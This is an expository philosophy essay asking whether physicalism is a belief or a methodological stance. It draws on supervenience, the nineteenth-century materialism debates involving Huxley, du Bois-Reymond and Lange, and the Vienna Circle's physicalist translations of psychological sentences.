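# Physicalism, materialism and the scientific method: is a commitment to physical explanation a belief or a methodological stance?

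## What physicalism says, and how a belief differs from a stance

Physicalism is the view that everything is physical or depends wholly on what is physical. It is the same sort of claim as the one attributed to the Greek philosopher Thales, that everything is water, or George Berkeley's eighteenth-century claim that everything is mental. Physicalists accept that toothaches, debts, elections and symphonies exist, but hold that these too are physical or depend wholly on physical things. The main rival is dualism, which holds that minds or experiences are something further that a full physical description of the world would leave out.

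Philosophers disagree about whether physicalism is true and about what sort of commitment it is. They usually treat it as a thesis, meaning a claim that is true or false and that a person can believe, doubt or test. Some add that the sciences now provide enough evidence to accept it. A minority, following the philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen, regard it as a stance, which is a cluster of attitudes, commitments and policies that may include beliefs but is not just a belief.

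### Two words and two questions

"Materialism", the older word, historically named the doctrine that everything is matter, understood as inert stuff with size, shape and motion. Gravity is physical but does not fit that description, so some writers use "materialism" for the old doctrine and "physicalism" for its modern successor. Others distinguish the words because the philosophers who introduced "physicalism" in the 1930s used it for a claim about language. Daniel Stoljar, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001), uses the two interchangeably because philosophers have largely abandoned that claim and many present-day physicalists call themselves materialists. David Lewis, in *Reduction of Mind* (1994), deliberately kept the name "materialism". He thought that changing it because physicists now recognise fields as well as matter would be either pedantry or "a tacky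 marketing ploy".

Stoljar distinguishes the question of what "everything is physical" means from the question of whether it is true. The question of meaning comes first, because nobody can weigh evidence for a claim without knowing what would make it true. It has two parts: what makes something count as physical, and what relation everything else must bear to the physical things. Thales's claim that everything is water raises similar questions about what he meant by water and in what sense a donkey is water. What counts as physical is a hard problem with its own literature, but it is enough to begin with the rough idea that physical properties are mass, charge, position, and whatever else physicists attribute to planets and particles.

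### Supervenience, identity and explanation

Lewis explained the relation with a picture made of a million pixels, each either light or dark. The picture may be symmetrical, or cluttered, or look like a face, but there is nothing to it except which pixels are light and which are dark. Two pictures cannot differ in symmetry unless they differ in at least one pixel, so philosophers say that the symmetry *supervenes* on the pixels. The general definition in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Mind* is that one class of properties, F, supervenes on another, G, when things cannot differ in their F-properties without differing in their G-properties. The converse need not hold, since flipping a pixel in the corner of a cluttered picture can leave it just as cluttered.

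According to physicalism, the physical facts are like the pixels, and pains, beliefs and prices are like the symmetry. Stoljar states the resulting thesis in terms of possible worlds, that is, complete ways things could have been:

- Physicalism is true of a world if and only if every physical duplicate of that world is a duplicate of it in all respects.

In other words, a world that duplicated every particle and field in ours would also duplicate every toothache. Lewis added a restriction, because materialism is meant to be a claim about how our world happens to be. There might have been a world that matched ours particle for particle but also contained a ghost with basic properties that nothing in our world has, and that possibility should not refute physicalism about our world. Lewis therefore compared only worlds without fundamental properties "alien to actuality".

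Most philosophers accept that physicalism requires supervenience, but many doubt that supervenience is enough. Stoljar repeats Kit Fine's example of Socrates and the set whose only member is Socrates. Any world that contains Socrates also contains the set, so facts about the set supervene on facts about the man, even though a set is a very different kind of thing from a man. Similarly, a dualist can hold that pains are distinct from anything physical but that the physical facts necessitate them. That dualist accepts supervenience and rejects physicalism. Some physicalists reply that this position makes no sense, because distinct things cannot have necessary connections between them (a principle that goes back to David Hume). More often, physicalists concede that supervenience is not enough and look for a tighter relation.

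The strictest version of physicalism identifies each mental property with a physical property. For example, being in pain is having certain nerve fibres fire, much as being water is being H2O. Identity rules out every kind of dualism, but it is a strong claim. If an octopus, whose nervous system is very unlike ours, can be in pain, then pain is not identical with a type of firing found only in humans. Supervenience avoids this problem because it requires only that a perfect physical copy of the octopus also be in pain. Stoljar makes the same point with the United States Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, which has legal power over lower courts. Physicalism might be true even though it would be odd to look for a property in physics that is identical with that power.

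Reductive explanation is different again because it concerns what someone could work out. Anyone with a list of the pixels and a definition of symmetry can show that the picture is symmetrical. In 1961, the philosopher of science Ernest Nagel described the scientific version, in which one derives the laws of one theory from those of another using "bridge laws" that connect their vocabularies. For pain, this would mean starting from facts about neurons and deriving that the person is in pain.

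Supervenience does not guarantee that anyone can do this, as a calculation in Lewis's *Reduction of Mind* shows. A million pixels, each light or dark, can form two to the millionth power pictures. Each property of pictures divides them into those that have it and those that lack it, so the number of properties is two raised to *that* number. Every one of them supervenes on the pixels, but nearly all are far too complicated for anyone to detect or name. Lewis argued that mental features must be exceptions, with some simplicity to be found in them, because people manage to keep track of one another's moods and opinions. Finding that simplicity takes work beyond the claim of supervenience.

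Writers disagree about whether to call this kind of dependence reduction. Lewis held that in cases like the picture "supervenience is reduction", and complained that thousands of others recommend supervenience as a way to avoid reductionism. Whichever label they use, a person can consistently believe that pain depends wholly on the physical and admit that nobody knows how to derive the pain from the physics.

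### Naturalism as a rule and as a belief

Physicalism is closely related to naturalism, a word that covers both a claim about the world and a rule for inquiry. David Papineau distinguishes them in his entry on naturalism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Metaphysical naturalism (Papineau says "ontological") is the belief that nature is all there is, with no supernatural or "spooky" entities. Methodological naturalism gives scientific method a general authority over how to investigate reality. In debates about religion, "methodological naturalism" refers more narrowly to the rule that scientists should seek only natural explanations and never appeal to a god's actions.

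Critics of evolutionary biology have charged that following the narrower rule means tacitly accepting the belief. *Methodological Naturalism and Philosophical Naturalism* (2000) discusses this charge. Logically, the rule does not require the belief. A practising Catholic geneticist can look only for chemical causes in the lab without contradiction. Whether a long run of success with the rule would be evidence for the belief is a separate question.

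Someone can also be a naturalist in either sense without being a physicalist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Naturalism* lists David Chalmers among the philosophers who understand the term "naturalism" broadly. Chalmers has argued for a naturalist view that is also dualist, in which experience, meaning what it is like for someone to see, feel or taste something, is a further feature of the world beyond the physical ones, though laws of nature tie it to the brain.

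### The marks of a belief and of a stance

Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, describe belief as the attitude we have when we regard something as true. On the usual account, people form beliefs in response to evidence, rely on them when they reason, and act as though they were true. Beliefs also seem to come in degrees, which many researchers represent as numbers from 0 (certainty that the claim is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Lewis held materialism in this way. He called it a thesis, said that he believed it, and argued that present-day physics already goes a long way towards a complete list of fundamental properties and that we can reasonably hope future physicists will finish the list in the same style. Given that record, he thought, we may "provisionally accept" that every fundamental property found in our world is physical.

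Philosophers disagree about how closely belief must follow evidence. Mandelbaum and Ballarini mention delusions and some religious and political convictions, which guide action as beliefs do but hardly change in response to contrary evidence. Some philosophers conclude that belief need not respond to evidence at all, others that these convictions are a different state of mind, and others that something such as the wish to protect one's self-image masks their response to evidence. A stubborn physicalist might fit any of these descriptions, but what they believe is still a claim about the world that could be false.

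Chakravartty (2004), in *Stance relativism*, defines a stance as a strategy, or combination of strategies, for arriving at factual beliefs. An example is "Prefer the methods of the sciences to other methods." Unlike a belief, this policy does not describe anything, so it is neither true nor false, and a person commits to it rather than believing it. That commitment depends on what the person values, and it can outlast the beliefs the stance produces. A nineteenth-century physicist who gave up the idea that the world contains only particles, and came to believe in fields, changed a doctrine about what exists but could keep the same policy of consulting physics on the matter.

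Teller (2004), in *What Is a Stance?*, compares a stance to an ordinary policy. Teller is slightly colour-blind, has trouble judging which browns match, and might adopt a policy of never wearing brown. That policy can be wise or unwise, and easy or awkward to follow, but it makes no sense to call it false. Other considerations can override it, for instance when the only warm jacket in the house is brown. Policies also save effort. Guide dog trainers might use only Labradors because comparing every breed wouldn't be worth the work. A policy expresses values, but people can still argue for or against it.

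People can ask whether a stance is coherent. *The Nature and Provenance of Epistemic Stances* (2021), which summarises Chakravartty's later work, describes a requirement that a stance not lead its holder to beliefs that undermine the values behind it. The stance of someone who trusts only scientific methods because they want the truth would fail this test if they concluded, using those methods, that scientific methods are no guide to the truth. Many incompatible stances would pass, however, and evidence may not decide among them. Pils (2025), in *Meta-Stance Choice in the Scientific Realism Debate*, argues this for the dispute over whether to believe in the unobservable things that scientific theories describe. People want to believe truths and also to avoid errors, and these aims are in tension, so a cautious inquirer and a bold one may share all their evidence and still differ over how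 much to believe.

The boundary between belief and stance is less sharp than these lists suggest. People generally adopt a stance because they believe it is sensible, which for Chakravartty amounts to thinking that the claims it generates are likely to be true. Conversely, Teller points out that someone can hold a belief without supposing that reason could show it to be the only defensible one. Gamblers believe in this way that their number is about to come up. A physicalist could likewise sincerely believe in physicalism without claiming that everyone else is obliged to do so.

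A person can have either a belief in physicalism or a policy of physical explanation without the other. Many physicalists have both, but a psychologist may believe that everything is physical and spend a whole career explaining behaviour by motives and memories, with no policy of seeking physical explanations for them. Stoljar discusses a case from the philosopher Alyssa Ney, set in the year 3000, in which physicists have had to include irreducibly mental entities in their theories. Someone who still accepted whatever physicists said existed would have kept the policy but would no longer believe what physicalists believe. A dualist who studies experience purely by introspection has neither the belief nor the policy.

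### Two researchers and an anaesthetic

An invented case shows what difference this makes in practice. Rosa and Tomas work in the same laboratory. They press a hot probe to volunteers' forearms, give the volunteers slowly rising doses of an anaesthetic, record their brain activity, and ask them to rate the pain out of ten. As the dose rises, the ratings fall, and they reach zero while the volunteers can still answer.

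Rosa believes that physicalism is true, with a confidence of about 0.9, and thinks that the pain was a physical process which the drug stopped. Tomas has no opinion about whether everything is physical, but he looks for physical explanations as a matter of policy because they have tended to produce better drugs and more precise predictions. Many others work this way. Ney (2020), in *The Fundamentality of Physics*, finds a working assumption of this kind behind attempts to explain consciousness by such things as ion channels or the integration of information. Rosa and Tomas choose the same doses, run the same controls and sign the same paper, and the data favour neither position over the other. The data do not count against dualism either, because a dualist who thinks that brain activity *causes* pain would also expect the pain to stop when the drug suppresses that activity.

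Suppose the work goes on for forty years and one part of it keeps failing. The laboratory can predict a volunteer's rating from the recordings almost perfectly, but no one can say why that activity should hurt, or why it should feel like anything at all. Rosa has to decide what this shows about the world. She may conclude that physicalism is less likely than she thought and lower her confidence to 0.6. Or she may keep her confidence where it was, because she thinks pain can supervene on brain activity even if humans cannot derive it. That reply is consistent, but if forty years of failure do not lower her confidence, she should be able to say what would lower it.

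Tomas has no such figure to revise. He asks whether the policy is still useful. If it goes on yielding better anaesthetics, he may keep it. If it yields nothing more, he may suspend it for questions about experience and retain it for everything else, as Teller would put on the brown jacket in cold weather. He doesn't have to say that he was wrong about what pain is in either case. But he can still be criticised. He took up the policy to explain things, so if he keeps it long after it has stopped explaining anything, he is working against his own aim. Rosa can also ask him why he expected it to succeed with pain. If he answers that pain probably has a physical explanation, he has a belief after all, at least about pain, and forty years of failure count against that belief just as they count against hers.

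## Materialism before 1900: a doctrine about matter, then a rule for doing science

For most of its history, materialism was a doctrine about what the world is made of. The idea that someone could follow it as a rule for research without accepting the doctrine became prominent only in the nineteenth century, after physicists had changed their account of matter several times.

### From atoms to fields

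*History of Materialism and Criticism of Its Present Importance* (1866), by the German philosopher Friedrich Albert Lange, begins with Democritus, who taught in the fifth century BC that nothing exists except atoms and empty space. Democritus's atoms were solid, uncuttable, eternal and too small to see. They differed in size and shape, and they moved and collided by necessity, with no purpose guiding them. Colours and tastes were effects of the atoms on a perceiver, not properties of the atoms themselves, and the soul was a collection of especially fine, smooth atoms. This was a definite claim about the world, which would be false if matter could be divided forever or if there were no empty space.

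Pierre Gassendi revived atomism in the seventeenth century, when it became part of the mechanical philosophy. Mechanical philosophers tried to explain physical events by the size, shape and motion of bodies that push one another on contact. René Descartes rejected empty space and held that minds are not material, but his physics used the same few properties. Thomas Hobbes used them to explain people as well. Berkeley later denied that inert matter of this kind exists.

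Isaac Newton's law of gravitation, published in 1687, did not fit this picture. Under the law, two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂, a distance r apart, attract each other with a force proportional to m₁m₂/r². Mass is not on the mechanical philosophers' list, since a ball of lead and a ball of cork can have the same size, shape and motion but different masses. Force fits even less well, because the Earth holds the Moon in its orbit from a great distance, and the law includes nothing between them that does the pulling. Followers of Descartes complained that Newton had brought back the "occult" qualities that the mechanical philosophy had banished (van Fraassen, *Science, Materialism, and False Consciousness*, 1995).

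Newton's law of gravitation predicted the motions of the planets so well that materialists changed their doctrine rather than reject the law. Anyone who accepted Newton's physics could no longer say that there are only atoms and the void, because there were forces too. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, materialists after Newton must therefore have held a different thesis from Democritus. Joseph Priestley, a chemist and dissenting minister, argued in 1777 that matter consists of powers of attraction and repulsion and is not solid. He thought this helped materialism, since it is easier to believe that active matter can think than that inert matter can.

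Matter lost more of its defining properties in the nineteenth century. Gustav Fechner and Wilhelm Weber considered whether atoms might have no size, in which case matter would not take up space. Lange remarked that atoms were becoming more uncertain even as molecules became better known. Physicists also came to treat light as a wave in the aether, a continuous medium that supposedly filled all space and did not consist of particles. In the 1860s James Clerk Maxwell described light as a wave in the electromagnetic field, which has a strength and direction at every point, even where there is no body. Maxwell still thought of the field as a condition of the aether. In the early twentieth century physicists gave up the aether and kept the field, which is not solid, has no shape of its own, and can occupy the same place as another field.

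Few people took any of this as a refutation of materialism, though van Fraassen has since used the history to question whether materialism is a thesis at all. Materialists still agreed that the human body, including the brain, works by the same laws as everything else, and that thought depends on the body. In 1749, for example, the English physician David Hartley attributed all thought and sensation to vibrations in the brain. He also believed in miracles and in a soul that uses the brain as its instrument. Lange counted him as a materialist anyway, because brain vibrations must follow the laws of the material world, and on Hartley's theory thoughts follow the vibrations. The materialists' shared claim has content and could be false, but it specifies very little about what matter is.

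### The controversy of the 1850s

In Germany people quarrelled publicly over this claim about the brain. The zoologist Ernst Haeckel (1900) dated the revival of materialism to 1855, the year of Ludwig Büchner's *Force and Matter* and Carl Vogt's *Superstition and Science*. Vogt was attacking the physiologist Rudolf Wagner, who had defended the immortal soul at an assembly of German scientists the year before. Vogt had already caused a scandal by writing that "thought is to the brain what the bile is to the liver", or urine to the kidneys. The French physician Pierre Cabanis had made a similar comparison half a century earlier, writing that the brain secretes thought. The physiologist Jacob Moleschott described how the same matter circulates through soil, plants and human bodies, and became known for the slogan "no thought without phosphorus".

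The materialists argued, roughly, that every force scientists had found belongs to some piece of matter, and that mental activity varies with the condition of the brain. They concluded that thought is an activity of the brain and that there is no soul that could survive the brain's death. The evidence that mental activity varies with the brain's condition was good but, like Rosa and Tomas's results with the anaesthetic, it was compatible with dualism.

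Büchner's book sold very well, and Lange thought its lack of scientific precision was one reason. Lange mocked Büchner for dating the law of conservation of energy from the book's fifth edition, when Robert Mayer had announced it in 1842 and Hermann von Helmholtz had published a treatise on it in 1847. By omitting the law from earlier editions, Büchner had missed a better argument for materialism than any materialists then had. If the energy in a brain changes only through physical exchanges, it is hard to see what effect a soul could have on it.

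### Huxley's materialist vocabulary

In *On the Physical Basis of Life*, a lecture given in Edinburgh on a Sunday evening in November 1868, the English biologist Thomas Henry Huxley defended much of what the German materialists wanted, then denied that he was one of them. He described protoplasm, the semi-fluid substance inside living cells, streaming through the hairs of a nettle and creeping in the white cells of a drop of blood. Every sample chemists had examined contained carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, and plants built protoplasm from carbonic acid, water and nitrogen salts, none of which is alive.

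Huxley rejected the common view that living matter must contain something extra, called vitality, by comparing living matter to water. At freezing point, hydrogen and oxygen are gases, whereas water is a brittle, crystalline solid. Yet nobody concluded that something called "aquosity" entered the gases when they combined. Chemists assumed that the properties of water result from those of its parts, even though they could not yet show how. Huxley saw no reason to treat protoplasm differently. He argued that if the life of a fungus results from the molecules of its protoplasm, so must the life of an animal, because its protoplasm is essentially the same. The same had to be true of his own thoughts as he spoke, which he called "the expression of molecular changes" in the matter of life.

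Huxley admitted that these statements were materialistic in their terms and said that they were substantially true, but he also said that materialism involves "grave philosophical error". Following David Hume, he argued that we know only the states of our own consciousness and the order in which they occur. "Matter" and "spirit" are both names for the unknown cause of these states. We also never observe that anything *must* happen. Unsupported stones have always fallen, and we have every reason to expect that they will, but when we change "will" to "must" we add an idea of necessity that is not in the facts. The materialist who says that there is nothing but matter, force and necessity therefore claims to know what nobody can know. Huxley compared asking whether anything else exists to asking about the politics of the inhabitants of the moon.

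Huxley thought that describing the world in terms of matter and describing it in terms of spirit each had a certain relative truth, but that scientists should choose the materialist vocabulary because it is more useful. It connects thought with the rest of nature and leads people to investigate the physical conditions of thought, which they can examine and may one day learn to control. He called the vocabulary of spirit "utterly barren". He compared a scientist who slid from using materialist symbols to believing in materialism to a mathematician who mistook the *x*'s and *y*'s of a problem for real things.

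Huxley thought the scientific method could not tell us what matter is or show that its laws are necessary, but he set almost no limit on what the method could cover. He predicted that physiologists would extend "the realm of matter and law" until it included knowledge, feeling and action.

### Du Bois-Reymond's two limits

Four years later Emil du Bois-Reymond argued in *Über die Grenzen des Naturerkennens* ("On the Limits of the Knowledge of Nature") that scientists would never explain feeling. He was a Berlin physiologist known for his work on electricity in nerves, and he was speaking to an assembly of German scientists and physicians in Leipzig. He began by defining scientific knowledge of nature as tracing all changes in bodies back to motions of atoms, caused by constant forces between them.

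He then imagined a mind that had completed this task. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had described such a mind, which knows the position of everything in the universe at one instant, and all the forces acting, and can calculate the whole past and future from them. It could work out who the Man in the Iron Mask was and on what day England will burn its last lump of coal. Du Bois-Reymond called such knowledge "astronomical" because astronomers already have something like it for the planets.

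He said that three snapshots of any system are enough to find the forces. Suppose an atom moving along a line is at positions x₁, x₂ and x₃ at three instants separated by the same tiny interval dt. It covers x₂ − x₁ in the first interval and x₃ − x₂ in the second. If these distances differ, the atom has accelerated, and its acceleration is (x₃ − 2x₂ + x₁)/dt². Multiplying this by the atom's mass gives the force on it.

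Du Bois-Reymond argued that if we had astronomical knowledge of a muscle or a gland, the only question left about it would be what matter and force are, which was his first limit. He reached the second by supposing that we had the same knowledge of a brain. We could then say which atoms of carbon, hydrogen and phosphorus move, and how, when someone enjoys music or has a raging pain in the face. This would be a triumph, but it would show us only matter in motion, and no motion we can imagine would explain why the person feels anything. He thought we could understand a dreamless sleeper as well as we could a muscle, but not once the sleeper had even the faintest dream.

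Du Bois-Reymond had two further arguments. The first was that, because energy is conserved, a motion produces another motion, or stored energy, of exactly equal amount. The mechanical cause passes completely into the mechanical effect, so nothing is left over to account for the sensation. The second was against people who hoped to solve the problem by supposing that each atom has a little consciousness. He said this would explain neither what consciousness is nor how many small consciousnesses make up a person's single consciousness.

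None of this made him a dualist. He asked his audience to imagine all of Julius Caesar's atoms put back together with the positions and velocities they had when Caesar stood at the Rubicon. He thought this artificial Caesar would have the same sensations, ambitions and memories as the original. In present-day terms, he accepted that the mind supervenes on the body but denied that anyone could derive one from the other. He even defended Vogt, saying that physiologists do not consider urine undignified and that Vogt was right that mental activity results from material conditions in the brain. He thought Vogt's mistake was to suggest that we could understand thought from the structure of the brain as we understand a secretion from the structure of a gland. Scientists have long said *ignoramus*, "we do not know", about the riddles of the physical world. Du Bois-Reymond said that they must say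 *ignorabimus*, "we shall not know", about the nature of matter and force and about how they could give rise to thought.

Many people objected to the word. The botanist Carl Nägeli answered with the motto "We know and we shall know". The socialist writer Joseph Dietzgen thought even this too timid and accused du Bois-Reymond of treating scientific knowledge as a poor substitute for some truer kind, like chicory for coffee. A better objection is that du Bois-Reymond moved too quickly from what we cannot imagine to what nobody will ever explain. In a preface of 1884, he answered that Laplace's mind would face the same limits, so they do not result from a lack of human intelligence. But he had defined scientific knowledge as knowledge of how atoms move, and by that definition even a perfect scientist would find only moving atoms in the brain. He did not show that later scientists could have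 no other concepts, and physicists soon stopped thinking of nature as nothing but atoms and central forces.

### Lange: a maxim but not a philosophy

Lange discussed the lecture at length when he rewrote his *History* in the 1870s. He agreed with its main point and restated it with two imaginary worlds. People in both have the same history and make the same gestures and sounds, but in one world everything runs like an automaton and nobody feels or thinks anything. Laplace's mind would use the same formula for both worlds, and no scientist could tell them apart. Philosophers in the twentieth century revived this kind of case to argue against physicalism. Lange used it more modestly, to show what physical research can detect. He thought we reject the unfeeling world only because each of us is conscious and assumes that similar creatures are too.

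The example depends on the physical account being complete, and Lange insisted that it is. If a thought could push one atom in the brain a millionth of a millimetre off its course, the formula would be useless. Soldiers march because their nerves make their muscles contract, and the nerves act because of earlier physical events in the brain.

Langwieser, a specialist in brain diseases, objected in an 1873 pamphlet that Laplace's mind would know what an idea is, because it could calculate every idea as a movement of atoms, together with all its effects, and the nature of a thing is nothing more than what it does. Lange replied that this assumes exactly what du Bois-Reymond doubted. That reply is fair, but Langwieser had identified the central question, which is whether there is more to a pain than its causes and effects. Du Bois-Reymond's second limit disappears unless there is something more,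 which a list of causes and effects would leave out. His only support for this was the certainty each person has in feeling pain, and Langwieser doubted that we can learn what pain is from that certainty.

Lange corrected du Bois-Reymond on one point, and du Bois-Reymond changed the passage in a later edition. Du Bois-Reymond had said in his lecture that Laplace's mind would see the atoms of the brain move as if in a dumb show, without understanding their gestures. Lange answered that this mind could learn to understand them, much as a telegraph clerk learns to follow a message from the clicking of the lever. It would connect the atoms' motions with smiles and frowns and interpret these from its own feelings, which is how people understand one another. Lange concluded that the limit does not put any topic outside science and leave it to theology. He thought research into the mind could go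 on indefinitely, though it would never show how motion becomes feeling.

Lange concluded that materialism may be "an excellent maxim of scientific research" but is "no longer philosophy". Materialism as a philosophy is the claim that its principles make the whole world intelligible, so it fails if anything remains unintelligible, whereas a maxim does not include this claim. He also wrote that scientific research neither produces nor refutes materialism.

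He also had a more ambitious argument, based on Immanuel Kant's view that we know things only as they appear to us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Albert Lange* (2005) sets it out. Physiologists had shown that people do not perceive the world as it is. The brain combines two flat images on the retinas into one solid object and fills in the blind spot in each eye. Colours and sounds are our nerves' responses to vibrations that are nothing like them. A materialist can accept all this and say that the vibrations are real. But Lange argued that we know about vibrations, nerves and brains through the same senses, so these too are only pictures of something unknown. Even the three dimensions of space might belong to our way of perceiving. He concluded that a materialist who accepts everything the physiology implies becomes an idealist.

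Lange thought that only one materialist, Heinrich Czolbe, had faced this problem. Czolbe held that redness is already in the light and travels unchanged through the nerves to the brain. Nerves were known to carry electric currents, but Czolbe pointed to reports that the current weakens when a nerve is excited, and concluded that the current does not carry the sensation. Lange agreed that this theory would save materialism if it were true, but accused Czolbe of twisting the evidence.

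The argument proves less than Lange wanted. Physiologists used their eyes to discover the blind spot, and what they learned was true. The senses simplify and distort, but careful measurement may still be able to correct them. By the end of the century, critics had also pointed out a difficulty within Lange's own position. He said that unknown things in themselves cause our sensations, but he also held that cause and effect are part of how we organise experience, so he had no right to apply them to anything beyond it.

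Lange judged materialism, as a maxim, by its results, and found them mixed. He thought ancient materialists had contributed little to science because they held rigidly to their atoms, while the followers of Plato and Pythagoras had contributed a great deal. Materialism's record since Gassendi and Newton was far better. Still, Lange called it "conservative in science". Materialists stay close to the evidence of the senses, which protects them from fantasy, but they are content with the world as it appears and have little urge to ask the paradoxical questions that lead to new ideas.

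### Using a method everywhere

Huxley and Lange both wanted scientists to use materialist methods everywhere, but neither accepted materialism. Their position may be inconsistent, because someone who expects a method to fail in some area has a reason not to use it there.

Still, a person can use a method everywhere without believing it will succeed everywhere. A doctor may order the same blood test for every patient with an unexplained fever and expect it to find the cause in only half of them. But the doctor must believe that the test works often enough to be worth the cost and that there is no better one. Huxley's case for materialist vocabulary rests on a similar belief. He would have been wrong if physiologists had learned nothing about thought by studying the brain while students of the soul had made steady progress.

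But Huxley believed much more than that. He said that to do any good in the world people need to believe that they can discover the order of nature "to an extent which is practically unlimited", and he expected physiologists to bring feeling and action under physical law. This is close to believing that the method will work everywhere. He stopped short of materialism because he thought that even complete success would not tell us what matter is. Lange likewise believed that energy is conserved in the brain without exception, which physiologists later tested by measuring the energy that living bodies take in and give out. If he was wrong, and thoughts do sometimes move atoms, then looking only for physical causes of what people do is bad advice.

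Huxley and Lange's separation of method from doctrine therefore holds up, but only because the doctrine they rejected was about the ultimate nature of things. They kept many beliefs about how the world works, and a present-day physicalist who makes no claim about what physical things are in themselves could share most of them. Du Bois-Reymond took a greater risk, because he would be wrong if scientists one day derived the feeling of pain from the physics of the brain. Huxley and Lange could reply that the scientists had only described appearances more fully. But no discovery could support their rejection of materialism either, so it depends entirely on their arguments about the limits of knowledge.

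Both men also thought the separation was hard to maintain in practice. Lange noticed that almost all the people who had revived materialism in Germany were scientists, and he was not surprised. He thought the materialist is right on any question that research can settle, so people who spend their lives on such questions easily come to believe there are no others. His remedy was to teach scientists more philosophy and history, so that they would regard their theories "without enmity and without credulity".

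## Physicalism as a rule about the language of science, 1930 to 1950

Huxley recommended a materialist vocabulary to scientists while rejecting materialism. About sixty years later the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers, mathematicians and scientists, made a more radical proposal about the language in which scientists should state their results. The social scientist Otto Neurath coined the word "physicalism" for this proposal in the early 1930s, and the philosopher Rudolf Carnap soon adopted the term.

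Members of the Circle generally held that a statement about the world has content only if some observation could count for or against it. They thought metaphysical doctrines failed this test, because no observation would favour the claim that the world is ultimately material over the claim that it is ultimately spiritual. Huxley had said that nobody could answer such questions, but the Circle considered the questions themselves meaningless, which made materialism as empty as its rivals. Crawford's *The Myth of Logical Behaviourism and the Origins of the Identity Theory* quotes Carnap's 1935 statement that physicalism "has nothing to do with any such theses as monism, dualism or parallelism".

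### Why science needed a common language

One reason for the proposal was that scientists must be able to check one another's statements. In *The Logical Structure of the World* (1928), Carnap had tried to define the concepts of science starting from the experiences of a single person. Neurath complained that this was a remnant of idealism. It also made checking difficult. If a psychologist writes "I see red now" in an experimental record, and the sentence refers to something only she can experience, her colleagues cannot test it. A sentence about the position of a needle on a dial does not have this problem. Even people with different senses can check the same physical fact, as when a deaf physicist reads the frequency of a note from an instrument.

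The other reason was to connect the sciences. Predicting how many people a heatwave will kill, for example, requires an argument that combines meteorology, physiology and facts about how people live. The Circle thought a shared language would make it easier to combine them. Many German academics of the time, by contrast, believed that the study of human beings needed fundamentally different methods from the study of nature.

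Carnap said that psychologists could study whatever they pleased and use their own terms, such as "anger", as long as physical definitions of those terms were possible. He treated translating psychological terms and deriving psychological laws as separate questions. He suspected that the laws of psychology would turn out to be special cases of the laws of physics, but regarded this as unproved. Neurath rejected the same idea about the laws of sociology. Carnap used "physics" to mean any science that traces its concepts back to numbers assigned to points in space and time, rather than the laws that physicists then accepted. Hempel later asked which physics a physicalist has in mind.

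### Translating "A is excited"

Carnap (1932), in *Psychology in Physical Language*, compared the sentence "Mr. A is now excited" with "This wooden support is very firm". Someone who sees the colour and shape of the wood, and knows that wood of that kind is usually firm, can infer that the support is firm. Someone who sees A's face or handwriting, and knows that people who look or write like that are usually excited, can infer that A is excited. More often people rely on an immediate impression. Either method can go wrong, since the support may give way and A may turn out to have been calm. Both sentences must therefore say more than that somebody had a certain impression.

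Carnap said the sentence about the wood means that the support has a physical structure that resists bending and breaking under a load. The sentence about A means that his body, especially his nervous system, is in a physical state with a fast pulse and rapid breathing. In that state he will answer questions vehemently and unsatisfactorily, and move about in agitation when exposed to certain stimuli. Nobody in 1932 could describe the state of the nervous system directly, but Carnap argued that people can refer to it by its effects, just as they can call wood firm without knowing its microscopic structure.

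He then imagined someone who said that firmness was a hidden power, distinct from the structure of the wood but always accompanying it. Physicists would dismiss this idea, yet most psychologists made the same kind of claim about excitement. Carnap argued that every test of whether A is excited is a test of A's bodily state, and that the claim that excitement is something more than this state therefore has no content.

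This argument is harder to accept for "I am now excited", because the speaker seems to know about the excitement directly. Carnap answered with the example of a tired child who says "Now I am happy to be in bed". The child learned the words from his mother, who had said "Now you are happy to be in bed" on similar evenings. She could only have been describing the state of his body, so Carnap concluded that the child's sentence describes that too. But how someone learns a word does not settle what it refers to. A child might learn the word "wind" by watching trees bend, but the word would still refer to moving air.

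Carnap also thought that the physical version seems to leave something out because people confuse the content of the sentence "I see red" with the images that accompany it. Gergely Ambrus discusses this explanation in Damböck, Friedl and Höfer's *Ways of the Scientific World-Conception* (2024). The explanation, too, depends on the principle that a sentence has no content beyond what others can test.

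Carnap called two sentences translations of each other if each could be derived from the other by rules, which could include laws of nature. In a 1933 letter to Herbert Feigl, another member of the Circle, he used the example "N. has a visual image of a house". One translation was that N.'s organism is in the state of house-imagining, which follows by logic alone. Another would describe an electrochemical condition of N.'s body, and only scientific research could show that it was correct. Crawford therefore argues that textbooks are wrong to present Carnap as claiming that words for mental states simply mean behaviour.

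Carl Hempel, a younger philosopher close to the Circle, applied the same method to "Paul has a toothache" in a 1935 essay. His translation included Paul's blood pressure, digestion and processes in his central nervous system, as well as his words and gestures. The editor of Hempel (2000), a collection of his essays, reads him as holding that logic guarantees that *some* physical sentence matches the toothache sentence, but research is needed to find out which one.

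The principle about testing allowed logic to guarantee in advance what physiologists would find. If the sentence about Paul's toothache has content, something other people can observe must count for or against it, and a physical sentence can describe whatever that is. Anyone who rejects the principle has no reason to expect that every psychological sentence can be translated into a physical one.

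### Why the translations failed

Suppose someone tries to translate "Ana believes that it is going to rain" into a sentence about her behaviour, such as "Ana will take an umbrella when she goes out". She will do this only if she wants to stay dry, so the translation must include that condition, which is also psychological and needs its own translation. It can't be translated as "Ana acts in ways that keep her dry", because she may be mistaken about what will keep her dry. She acts in ways that she *believes* will keep her dry, so the translation again contains the word "believes". To take the umbrella, Ana must also remember where it is and not be trying to hide what she thinks about the weather. Each new condition mentions another mental state, so the translator never arrives at a sentence purely about behaviour. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this among the standard objections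 to behaviourism under the name "the intentional circle".

Statements about pain are also hard to translate into statements about behaviour, even though people wince and cry out without deciding to. In *Brains and Behaviour*, Putnam (1968) imagined a community of "super-spartans" who think it important never to show pain. After years of training, the adults no longer wince, scream or sweat, though they may say in a pleasant, even voice that they are in agony. He then imagined that after millions of years their children are born with the same convictions, so even the babies do not cry. These people still feel pain and dislike it, but what they do about it depends on their other beliefs and desires. Their reports do not make the translation work, because a report is good evidence of pain only if the speaker is sincere, and sincerity is itself a mental state.

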